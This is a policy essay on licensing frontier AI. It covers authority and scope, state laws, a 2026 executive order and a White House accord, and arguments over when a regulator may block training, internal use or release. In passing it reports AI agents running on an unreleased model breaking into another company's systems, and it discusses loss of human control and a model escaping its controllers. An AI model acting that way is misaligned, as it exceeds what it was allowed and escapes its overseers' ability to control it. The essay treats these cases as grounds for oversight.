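# The Limits of a Regulator's Authority to License Frontier AI, and How That Authority Is Lost

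## Licensing frontier AI: the terms and the present position

A licensing regime for frontier AI would make it unlawful to train or release the most capable AI models without permission from a public body. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones now available, so a model that needed a licence one year could fall behind the frontier the next. Several governments, developers and campaign groups want such a regime, and most of them say the licensing power should cover only safety.

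Suppose a regulator tests a new model, finds that it could help someone attack a power grid, and refuses to allow its release. Few people would object. Now suppose the next model is useless for attacks but criticises the government skilfully. Most supporters of licensing would say the regulator may not refuse that one. But in both cases the same office would be withholding the same permission from a similar company, and if it keeps its tests secret, an outsider cannot tell one refusal from the other.

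The second refusal has real counterparts. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products say. The institute fears that vetting before release would give American officials similar leverage. It reasons that if government approval is all a developer still needs to start earning revenue, officials can extract concessions, at first for good ends and later to restrict speech. Adam Conner, on the other side of American politics, shares this fear. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding control over a model's content as a condition of release. Both are opinion pieces, and neither reports a case of an American agency doing this.

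### Authority, power, legitimacy and scope

A licence is permission from a public body to do something that would be unlawful without it, here training or releasing a model. To grant or refuse a licence, the body needs authority, which is the right to issue directives that others have a duty to obey. Power is the ability to make others comply, and a body can have one without the other. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI held back the general release of its model GPT-5.6 because the United States government asked it to. The government plainly had power over the launch, but it does not follow that OpenAI had a duty to wait. Lawyers also use "a power" in a narrower sense, to mean something a statute enables an official to do, such as revoking a permit. Having such a power is good evidence of authority but not proof, because an official may use it for a purpose the statute was not meant to serve.

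Writers on regulation often fail to distinguish two senses of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if its exercise of power is rightful, and in the sociological sense if people accept that exercise as rightful. Opinion polls are evidence only of sociological legitimacy. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September survey in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That figure does not show that any particular body has the right to stop a particular model.

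Scope is the range of subjects, persons, actions and reasons to which a regulator's authority extends. In the cases of the power grid and the critic, the subject (frontier models), the persons (developers) and the action (refusing release) are the same, and only the reason differs. A statute can limit the first three fairly easily by defining a model, a developer and a list of permitted orders. Limiting reasons is harder, because officials can write down a reason other than the one they acted on.

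### Before training, before internal use, before release

A law can require permission at more than one point in a model's life. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides that life into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. Other designs need only one licence. A regulator could grant it before development begins and attach conditions to every later stage, or could require it only at deployment and then examine how the developer trained the model.

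A slightly different division is more useful for questions of authority, because the regulator knows different things and can prevent different harms at each point.

Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge only the developer's plans, computing hardware and security. These still matter. In Smith's example, a rival state steals a model during training from a poorly defended computing cluster. A licence required only for deployment would come too late to prevent the theft.

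At the stage before internal use, the model exists and the developer's own staff want to use it. Smith's three stages do not include this one, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that many governance proposals have overlooked it. The omission became hard to ignore in 2026, when OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face's systems. A model that can attack a power grid may be able to do so before it is released to any customer.

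By licensing, most people mean permission before release. At this stage the regulator can test a finished product. Delay is also most expensive for the developer, which has already paid to build the model and has customers waiting, so the leverage that worries the James Madison Institute is greatest here. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, this is the regulator's last chance to refuse, because nobody can recall the copies.

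### Licensing and the milder instruments

Governments can regulate developers in several ways other than licensing, and people in the debate do not always distinguish these from licensing. Smith, for example, describes licensing as a system in which developers "register" with a public body that then imposes safety practices on them.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the public body can do before release |
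|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Obtain permission | Refuse, or attach conditions |
| Registration | File its identity and basic facts | Record the filing |
| Disclosure | Publish or report its safety practices, tests and incidents | Penalise silence or falsehood |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its practices | Read the findings |
| Liability | Pay for harm it has caused | Nothing |

The defining feature of licensing is an official's discretion to refuse permission in advance. Smith argues for licensing by contrasting it with liability, which applies only after harm has occurred. If the harm is severe enough, compensation is a poor remedy.

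Milder requirements, such as registration and audits, can become licensing even if their names don't change. Registration becomes licensing once an official may reject a filing because of what the model can do, and an audit does once a developer may not release a model that fails it. A power to withdraw a model later differs from licensing because the developer doesn't need permission first. The European Commission has such a power under the European Union's AI Act, which lets it demand a model's withdrawal from the market.

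### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

The idea reached American politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to take the licence away. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, set out the proposal more carefully. It called for three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some means of securing compliance, for which licensing was one of several options.

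In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework in which an independent oversight body would license AI models. It covered general-purpose models of the class of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The first prominent licensing plan in Congress therefore already reached beyond catastrophic harms such as an attack on a power grid. The senators' September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is narrower. It would create a testing programme for advanced systems at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy such systems without taking part. This is closer to compulsory testing than to a licence in the strict sense.

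### The state laws

Congress has enacted none of this. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires an official's approval before release.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the California Legislature's digest, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report violations. New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and transparency reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according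 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

One provision in New York comes closer to a licence than anything in California. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the department's costs. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the statement as listing the company's identity, contact details and ownership. That information gives an official no grounds for refusing a dangerous model, so the requirement is a form of registration, even though it must be met before development begins.

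Illinois has gone further in another respect by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Supporters of stronger rules consider all three laws inadequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI is campaigning for mandatory federal standards and so has reason to stress this gap, but the law firms' descriptions of the New York and California laws support its claim. Both states require developers to publish a framework but do not decide whether it is good enough.

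### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to help decide which models are "covered frontier models". Officials were also to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so press accounts, which usually describe it as 30 days before release, understate how long the public might wait.

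Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer is narrow because it governs only how that section of the order is read. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. A developer facing a demand for preclearance therefore could not sue on the disclaimer alone, and would have to argue that the agency had no statutory basis for the demand. According to Just Security, that argument would succeed because the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and the courts would stop any attempt.

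### The unpublished framework of August

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the order's 60-day deadline, but it has not published it. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with selected companies. Companies that were not invited still did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

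Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Nolan, it covers closed-source models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, though neither phrase is clearly defined. Developers hand over a nearly launch-ready model, which is reviewed by a mixed group of officials rather than a single agency. Open-weight models seem not to be covered. Nolan also repeats a report that company employees would have limited access to a model during the review. If that is right, the framework affects internal use as well as release, which goes beyond what the June order mentions.

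Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) has posted, they accept that some portions might have to stay confidential but insist that he publish the standards, requirements and structure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) recorded that the framework was still secret in mid-October. The secrecy matters for the regulator's scope, because people can hold a regulator to the reasons it is allowed to act on only if they know what those reasons are.

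Critics with different politics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires permission but developers cannot safely act without it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute uses the phrase, and so do ARI and Conner. Conner concedes that none of the government's steps alone amounts to a licensing regime, and bases the argument on their sequence. The government restricted one company's models in June. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request, and in July the press reported that the administration had given it the "green light".

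This is consistent with Just Security's point about the courts, because a developer might be confident of winning a lawsuit and still prefer a 30-day wait to a year of litigation with the government. But Conner's evidence is one launch by one company. OpenAI said publicly that it was acting on a request, which is good evidence that officials asked. Conner only infers that OpenAI complied because it feared being treated as Anthropic was, though the inference is a natural one.

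### The September accord and its deadlines

By the autumn the administration's tone had changed. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

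The accord creates no legal duty, so in the terms of the table above it is an audit that firms are not required to undergo. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

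CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates later, at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. As CNA summarises it, the White House statement sets no penalty for missing a date.

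Crowell & Moring read the accord as a turn away from the scrutiny that the June order set up. That may be right, but the order's voluntary review and the export-control powers remain in place alongside the accord. Congress may still replace all three. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is already rewriting it. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law.

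## Does the danger of frontier AI justify a licence, and for what?

Congress may soon have to choose between a licence and the milder instruments. The case for a licence starts from the danger of the models, and it is easiest to examine as a list of premises:

1. Some frontier models can gravely harm people who neither built them nor chose to use them.
2. Some of that harm cannot be made good afterwards.
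3. Developers do not bear its full cost.
4. A regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough.
5. Disclosure, audit and liability fall short.

Therefore a developer should need permission. Each premise has serious critics, and someone could accept all five and still think a licence would do more harm than good.

### Whether a model can do grave harm

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, rejects premise 1 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function that can't hurt anyone until someone uses it, so developing one cannot be harmful. He thinks the law should instead regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

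The line between development and use was clearer in 2023. Developers now use models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while one of the models behind them was still unreleased. Howard could fairly answer that the harm still came from use. But in that case use begins inside the developer's own company, and a law that applies only once a hospital or a bank adopts the model would come too late to prevent such harm.

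People also disagree about how grave the harm could be. When Anthropic withheld its model Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, some doubted the danger. The reaction of other companies and senior officials is better evidence of the danger than Anthropic's word. Dean Ball observes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the effort to patch the flaws Mythos had found, and that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the banks.

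In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply that software has been "superhuman" at finding such flaws for years. Anyone could download it, and defenders ended up making good use of it. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and at real risk. That concession is enough to support premise 1 for cyberattacks. The premise is less secure for biological attacks, because an attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

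### Harm that nobody can repair

Smith argued against relying on liability because compensation is a poor remedy for severe harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, extends the point to insurance, bonds and compensation funds. These can help victims of a chemical plant explosion, but they all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe.

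Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting response was better patching, safer browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws, not restrictions on access to computers. How much harm is irreparable therefore depends partly on how well a society has prepared.

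Defenders can prepare for cyberattacks faster than for pandemics. An article in Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' warning might have been all that defenders needed against Mythos, whereas vaccines and stockpiles take much longer. So the danger of cyberattack mainly supports delaying a model while people patch their systems, whereas the danger of a pandemic would support refusing it outright, if refusal worked. But Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, so refusing one company's model would delay the danger by only a few months. A regulator that wanted to delay it for years would also have to restrict open-weight models and find some way to deal with foreign ones.

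### Who pays for it

Many critics think a licence burdens the wrong people. Kapoor and Narayanan object that it burdens toolmakers, although the people who misuse the tools are to blame. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would by default apply existing laws to AI applications, industry by industry.

This is persuasive as a view about blame, but premise 3 concerns incentives. Ball (2025), who opposes central licensing, gives the best illustration of it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulates only how AI is used, the police must pursue each fraud at the taxpayer's expense, while the developer may owe nothing and has little reason to prevent the next 10,000. Ball calls this unjust and concludes that any sound regime must make developers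 bear a meaningful share of such costs.

Caution is also expensive for developers. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, explains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A week's delay costs the company money, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Companies can act against this incentive, as Anthropic did when it held Mythos back, but Hatheway (2026) replies in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a safety regime "is not a safety regime" if it depends on who the chief executive is.

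### Telling dangerous models from safe ones

Ball's main objection to a licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, is that AI has too wide a range of uses. A trial can test a medicine for its intended use, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to one, and Ball doubts that a single body could master all the risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a testing scheme confined to four kinds of catastrophic risk. This makes premise 4 more believable, but anyone who later wants the regulator to cover more risks will face Ball's objection again with each one added.

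Even a narrow regulator may lack the knowledge it needs. Hatheway notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Ball wrote in June that administration officials did not know what standard would satisfy them and so would refuse every request for general release. Ball also thinks developers learn to make safeguards work mainly from large-scale public use, which pre-release tests cannot reproduce.

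An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The regulator's test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Safe | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| All models | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

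Only 1.8 of the 6.7 flagged models, or 27%, are dangerous, even though the test sounds accurate. If the regulator refused a licence to every flagged model, nearly three in four refusals would be mistakes.

It might still be right to hold back every flagged model at first. Doing so stops about 2.7 safe models for each dangerous one, so it is the better policy if releasing a dangerous model would do more than 2.7 times as much damage as withholding a safe one. A model that could help someone black out a region easily meets that condition. But the damage from withholding a safe model grows by the week, so the regulator should retest the flagged models quickly. A second test, equally accurate and with independent errors, would leave about 1.9 models flagged, of which 87% would be dangerous. It would also raise the number of dangerous models released from 0.2 to about 0.4. Independent errors are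 hard to get, since two evaluators who use the same benchmark will tend to miss the same things.

The same arithmetic can justify far too much restriction. About 1 in 470 of the models that pass the test is dangerous. By this reasoning, an official who believes that releasing a dangerous model would be 500 times as bad as withholding a safe one should withhold even the models that pass. An official who treats the possible harm as unlimited could justify refusing any model, whatever its test result.

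The result also depends on which models the regulator examines. If it lowers the threshold for examination until only 1 in 1,000 of the models it examines is dangerous, fewer than 2% of the models it flags will be dangerous. This is a reason to require a licence only for frontier models.

Errors on this scale give officials room to abuse their discretion. Even an honest regulator will wrongly flag about five safe models in every hundred, so one mistaken refusal does not prove bad faith. A dishonest regulator could therefore refuse a critic's flagged model, approve a friend's flagged model, and cite the test's uncertainty both times. A court would need the test results, the stated reasons and the decisions on other companies' models with similar scores to detect this. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts review before release in principle but asks for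 published thresholds, time limits, understandable outcomes and accountability.

Anthropic (2026), which would be among the regulated companies, offers a stricter option in its June 2026 policy framework. The agency could act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk, and developers could seek fast judicial review. However, one listed violation is a finding in a risk assessment or independent evaluation that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, which moves the judgement from the official to the evaluator, who will also make errors.

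### From disclosure to the power to block

Anthropic used to favour disclosure alone, and Amodei explains why its position changed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so rules written then might have demanded pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary policy, and Amodei warns that when requirements are a fixed list, those of little value can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. Disclosure was meant to gather evidence until legislators knew what to regulate. Amodei believes Mythos has now provided that evidence. He argues that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release.

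The administration's order of the same month, by contrast, disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Amodei's reasoning supports a narrower power than the one proposed. In 2023 Amodei preferred to wait because the risks were indefinite, and by Amodei's own account only the cyber risk has since become definite. Biological risks "may soon follow", Amodei writes, and serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The blocking power would cover both from the start. Amodei now thinks a pandemic is nearer, but it would have been just as terrible in 2023, so by the same reasoning its severity alone does not justify acting now.

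A simpler argument for premise 5 is that a developer can publish an accurate report on a dangerous model and still release it. The existing state laws are also mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the measures that became law mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. But these laws are too new for anyone to have seen whether they fail.

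Liability could be made tougher. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* discusses punitive damages as a way to deal with catastrophic risks that no insurer can cover. The threat of ruin would restrain a developer that knows its model is dangerous, but it would do much less to restrain one that is wrongly confident its model is safe. A court also can't collect more than the company owns.

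Ball's alternative is private governance. In the 2025 version, the government authorises several competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The obvious weakness is that a reckless company need not volunteer. Ball answered in June 2026 that an uncertified developer would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers, and added that governments could require the largest developers to hold a certificate "in order to participate in the AI field". A compulsory certificate is a licence, even if a private body issues it. The voluntary version is a real alternative, and its success depends on whether insurers and customers are as cautious as Ball expects.

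### The power that a licence creates

Howard's deepest objection would hold even if all five premises were true. If only a few companies may hold the most capable models and everyone else gets a restricted service, the people inside those companies gain an enormous advantage over everyone outside. Others will try to steal the models or bribe their way to them. Howard thinks the licensing board itself could become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would rather make powerful models open so that experts everywhere can find and counter threats.

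Opponents with different politics also worry about the concentration of power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may strengthen a few companies and agencies while diverting money from defending vulnerable systems. Apart from any advantage established AI companies might gain, Ball expects lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies to lobby a central regulator for rules against AI products that compete with them.

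Openness is a good answer where defenders can use a model as effectively as attackers, as they often can in software, but a poor one for biological weapons if, as Amodei argues, attackers there have a strong advantage. Still, Howard is right that a licence can create an imbalance. If a regulator refuses release but leaves the developer free to use the model, the company keeps the full model and the public gets nothing. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Howard accused Anthropic of this, saying that a company that wants AI research to slow down should not use its best model for that research. Whether the safety argument can answer this objection depends on which activity needs permission.

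### Permission to train

In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed licensing the deployment and only "potentially" the development of frontier models. The hesitation about development was sound, because before training there is nothing to test and premise 4 is at its weakest.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out steps towards requiring approval for training runs. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that it was acceptably safe, and eventually might need approval, as they do for a rocket launch. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise favours making developers argue for a model's safety before development begins. Belfield admits that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments therefore use the amount of computation in training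 as a stand-in for danger.

That stand-in has become less reliable. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, partly because of the time it spent reasoning about each question. Yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues more generally that rules tied to the size of training runs become less effective if capability comes increasingly from other sources.

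Before training, an official can check whether the developer could protect the finished model from thieves. Belfield reports that in September 2024 no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to defeat criminal gangs. The danger of theft would justify making permission to train conditional on good security, but not refusing permission because of an official's hunch about what the model will be able to do.

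Computer chips could be a powerful means of enforcing a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not perform a very large training run without a cryptographic licence. An authority could in effect revoke the licence by not renewing it. The paper contrasts this with building the same rules into every chip, which would make it hard to exert arbitrary power over any one developer. The cryptographic licence would give officials the most control at the training stage, when they know least about the model.

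### Permission to use a model internally

A model may be more dangerous inside the company than after release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often use versions of a model that comply with any request, and may let these versions read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Employees can change the model's instructions. Outsiders see none of this, because no customers are using the model and no independent researchers are testing it.

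Premise 5 is therefore strong here. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. California and New York have since covered internal use in their laws, but that coverage depends on the word "extensively", which Kwon and Casper point out neither law defines. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), current rules also don't specify what developers must disclose about models they use internally. An official who relies on disclosure will learn mostly what the company chooses to share.

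However, a licence is hard to design for this stage. Developers adjust internal models continually, so a test result may be out of date within days, and requiring permission for every change would in effect put an official in charge of the company's research. Lorica finds it more practical to make developers evaluate a model before using it to build its successor, but asks who would decide that the model was safe enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole instead of each model. That suits a model that keeps changing, but it also extends the regulator's authority to the company's procedures and internal decisions.

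Anthropic's framework would require developers to describe their substantially riskier internal models in published risk reports, but it does not clearly let the agency forbid the use of those models. Anthropic has an interest in this omission because it relies on its own models for research. The omission also leaves Howard's objection unanswered.

### Permission to release

At release, the regulator has a finished model to test. How hard any harm would be to repair depends on the form of release. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, so a power to order withdrawal would provide much of the protection that a licence would, although it could not undo a successful attack. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the safety argument for a licence is strongest for open-weight release, the form that Howard most wants to protect. The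 unpublished White House framework seems to reverse this priority, since according to press accounts it covers closed models but not open-weight ones.

A testing requirement still depends on whether the tests get done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. The institute observes that the requirement therefore constrains developers only as far as the centre has the capacity to test. If developers instead had to wait until testing was finished, a staff shortage would block releases without any official having to justify it.

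### How far the argument reaches

Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop, and predict that their demands will keep growing if they don't. The premises that justify licensing suggest its limits. If permission is necessary because a model may do grave and irreparable harm to outsiders, an official may refuse a model only for that reason, and not because of the developer's politics, the opinions in the model's output or the effect on a rival's sales. The power should also shrink when a premise fails. For example, once defenders have patched the flaws that a model could exploit, officials no longer have grounds to delay it.

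One objection is that powers often acquire justifications their first supporters never had in mind, as radio licences did. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, recalls that the United States licensed broadcasters to prevent interference and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry eroded those public purposes, and the licences came to protect their holders' business interests.

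That change was for the worse, but other additions would be reasonable, because a legislature should be able to act on what it learns about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation, for now, may be to gather evidence about those risks. Anthropic expects the list of covered risks to change, and Amodei thinks much stronger measures may become necessary.

A new purpose, though, needs its own argument, which may support a different power. The need for evidence justifies making developers hand over their models for testing, but it doesn't justify forbidding release once the testers have their results. If someone later wants the licence to cover biased hiring decisions, opponents will reply that courts can compensate rejected applicants, so supporters will need another argument for requiring permission in advance. Officials who already hold a veto will be tempted to use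 it for the new purpose before anyone has made that argument.

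## What counts as a safety function

If the statute defines the purpose of a veto, officials will find it harder to use the veto for other purposes. A safety function is a regulatory task whose purpose is to prevent serious harm from a model's capabilities or behaviour. Taxing AI companies is not a safety function, because its purpose is to raise money. Limiting a data centre's water use is not one either, because the model's capabilities or behaviour don't cause the harm.

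But an official who wanted to suppress criticism could use this definition to justify doing so, by arguing that criticism leads to unrest, that unrest is a serious harm, and that this harm comes from the model's behaviour. A statute meant to cover safety alone therefore needs to be more precise, and legislators have four main ways to make it so.

| Line | Example of a rule | A case where the regulator may act | A case where it may not |
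|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of harms | Refuse only for biological weapons or cyberattacks | A model that can attack one small company | A model that helps someone make nerve gas |
| Threshold of severity | Refuse only if the model could kill more than 50 people | A mass danger that nobody foresaw | A model that leads a few users to harm themselves |
| Limit on what is regulated | Examine only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train | A large model that criticises the government | A small model that can attack a power grid |
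| Limit on reasons | Act only on the results of safety tests | A critic's model that fails the tests | A critic's model that does as well as one already approved |

A limit on which models are regulated is the easiest kind to apply, since an official can count computing operations without judging danger. It also does the least to restrict the purposes for which the regulator may act, because once a model is large enough, the official may refuse to license it on any ground.

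A limit on the regulator's reasons needs another rule to define which reasons are permitted. But it prohibits an abuse that a list of safety functions allows. If an official approves a friend's model and then refuses a critic's model with the same cyberattack score, citing that score, the refusal complies with the list but violates the limit on reasons.

### Anthropic's thresholds and categories

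Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines all four. It applies to a developer whose models take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train and who also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with a much larger model, $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. That would be more accurate, but officials would have to judge what a model can do before they knew whether the law applied to it.

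Limits of this kind can also be very wide. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a training licence at the same 10^25 operations and a second licence for data centres capable of 10^17 operations per second. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that speed, and they would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations. Application developers would need a third licence and would have to declare what the model was for. ControlAI's list of forbidden capabilities would apply even to models below the thresholds. In a scheme like this, the thresholds determine how much a developer must do to comply, but no developer is outside the regulator's authority.

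Anthropic's list of harms has four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, the loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up any of these three. Its framework refers only to "significant" death, injury or damage, but Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes many harms that are large only in total. Ball's imagined 10,000 frauds in a day would cost $2 billion at $200,000 each, but a developer could argue that they were 10,000 small incidents.

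A closed list can leave out a danger simply because its drafters were thinking about others. Anthropic's categories omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas could pose a catastrophic risk under the California law and still fall outside Anthropic's list. Anthropic says it chose risks where the harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term, but it is not obvious that nerve gas fails that test.

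### Whether a list that can grow is a limit

Anthropic expects that the set of covered risks "may need to be adjusted over time", and Amodei's bad experience with fixed lists is a good reason to allow that. But the list doesn't limit a regulator that can add whatever it likes.

How well a list of harms limits the regulator depends on who may add to it, and when. If only the legislature can add a harm, the list binds the regulator fully, though it doesn't bind the state. If the regulator can add harms by making a rule, the list still protects a developer whose model is already under review, as long as the new rule applies only to later models. If an official can add a harm in the middle of a case, the list protects nobody. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify who could add a fifth category of risk. The agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and its rulemaking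 could "potentially play a broader role" in keeping guidance current, subject to safeguards against overbroad discretion.

A growing list also needs a test for additions. Anthropic's three criteria, that a harm be severe, hard to reverse and plausible soon, would cover too many harms. Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that AI will cause significant and lasting job losses, and warns that it could make autocratic repression permanent. Both harms meet these criteria, yet Amodei wants to confine the blocking power to the four listed risks and proposes other laws for jobs and repression.

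This position is consistent if the test has two further conditions. The first is that the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. Biological attacks and cyberattacks are misuse, and a model that escapes its controllers has malfunctioned, whereas people can lose their jobs when everyone uses a model lawfully and as intended. The second is that testers can find the danger by examining the model. They can measure how well it attacks a computer network, but they can't tell from the model whether a future government will use it to spy on dissidents. Anthropic states neither condition. A legislature that wanted its list to keep limiting the regulator as items were added would do well to write both into the statute.

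### Hard cases

Anthropic's list includes automated AI research, which is dangerous only indirectly, because it may produce more dangerous models or produce them sooner. If an indirect danger is enough to count, a regulator might also object to a model's skill at designing chips or raising money. Anthropic allows only one indirect link, from research "in key domains" to one of the other three risks, but it doesn't name the domains, and research on AI can improve almost any capability.

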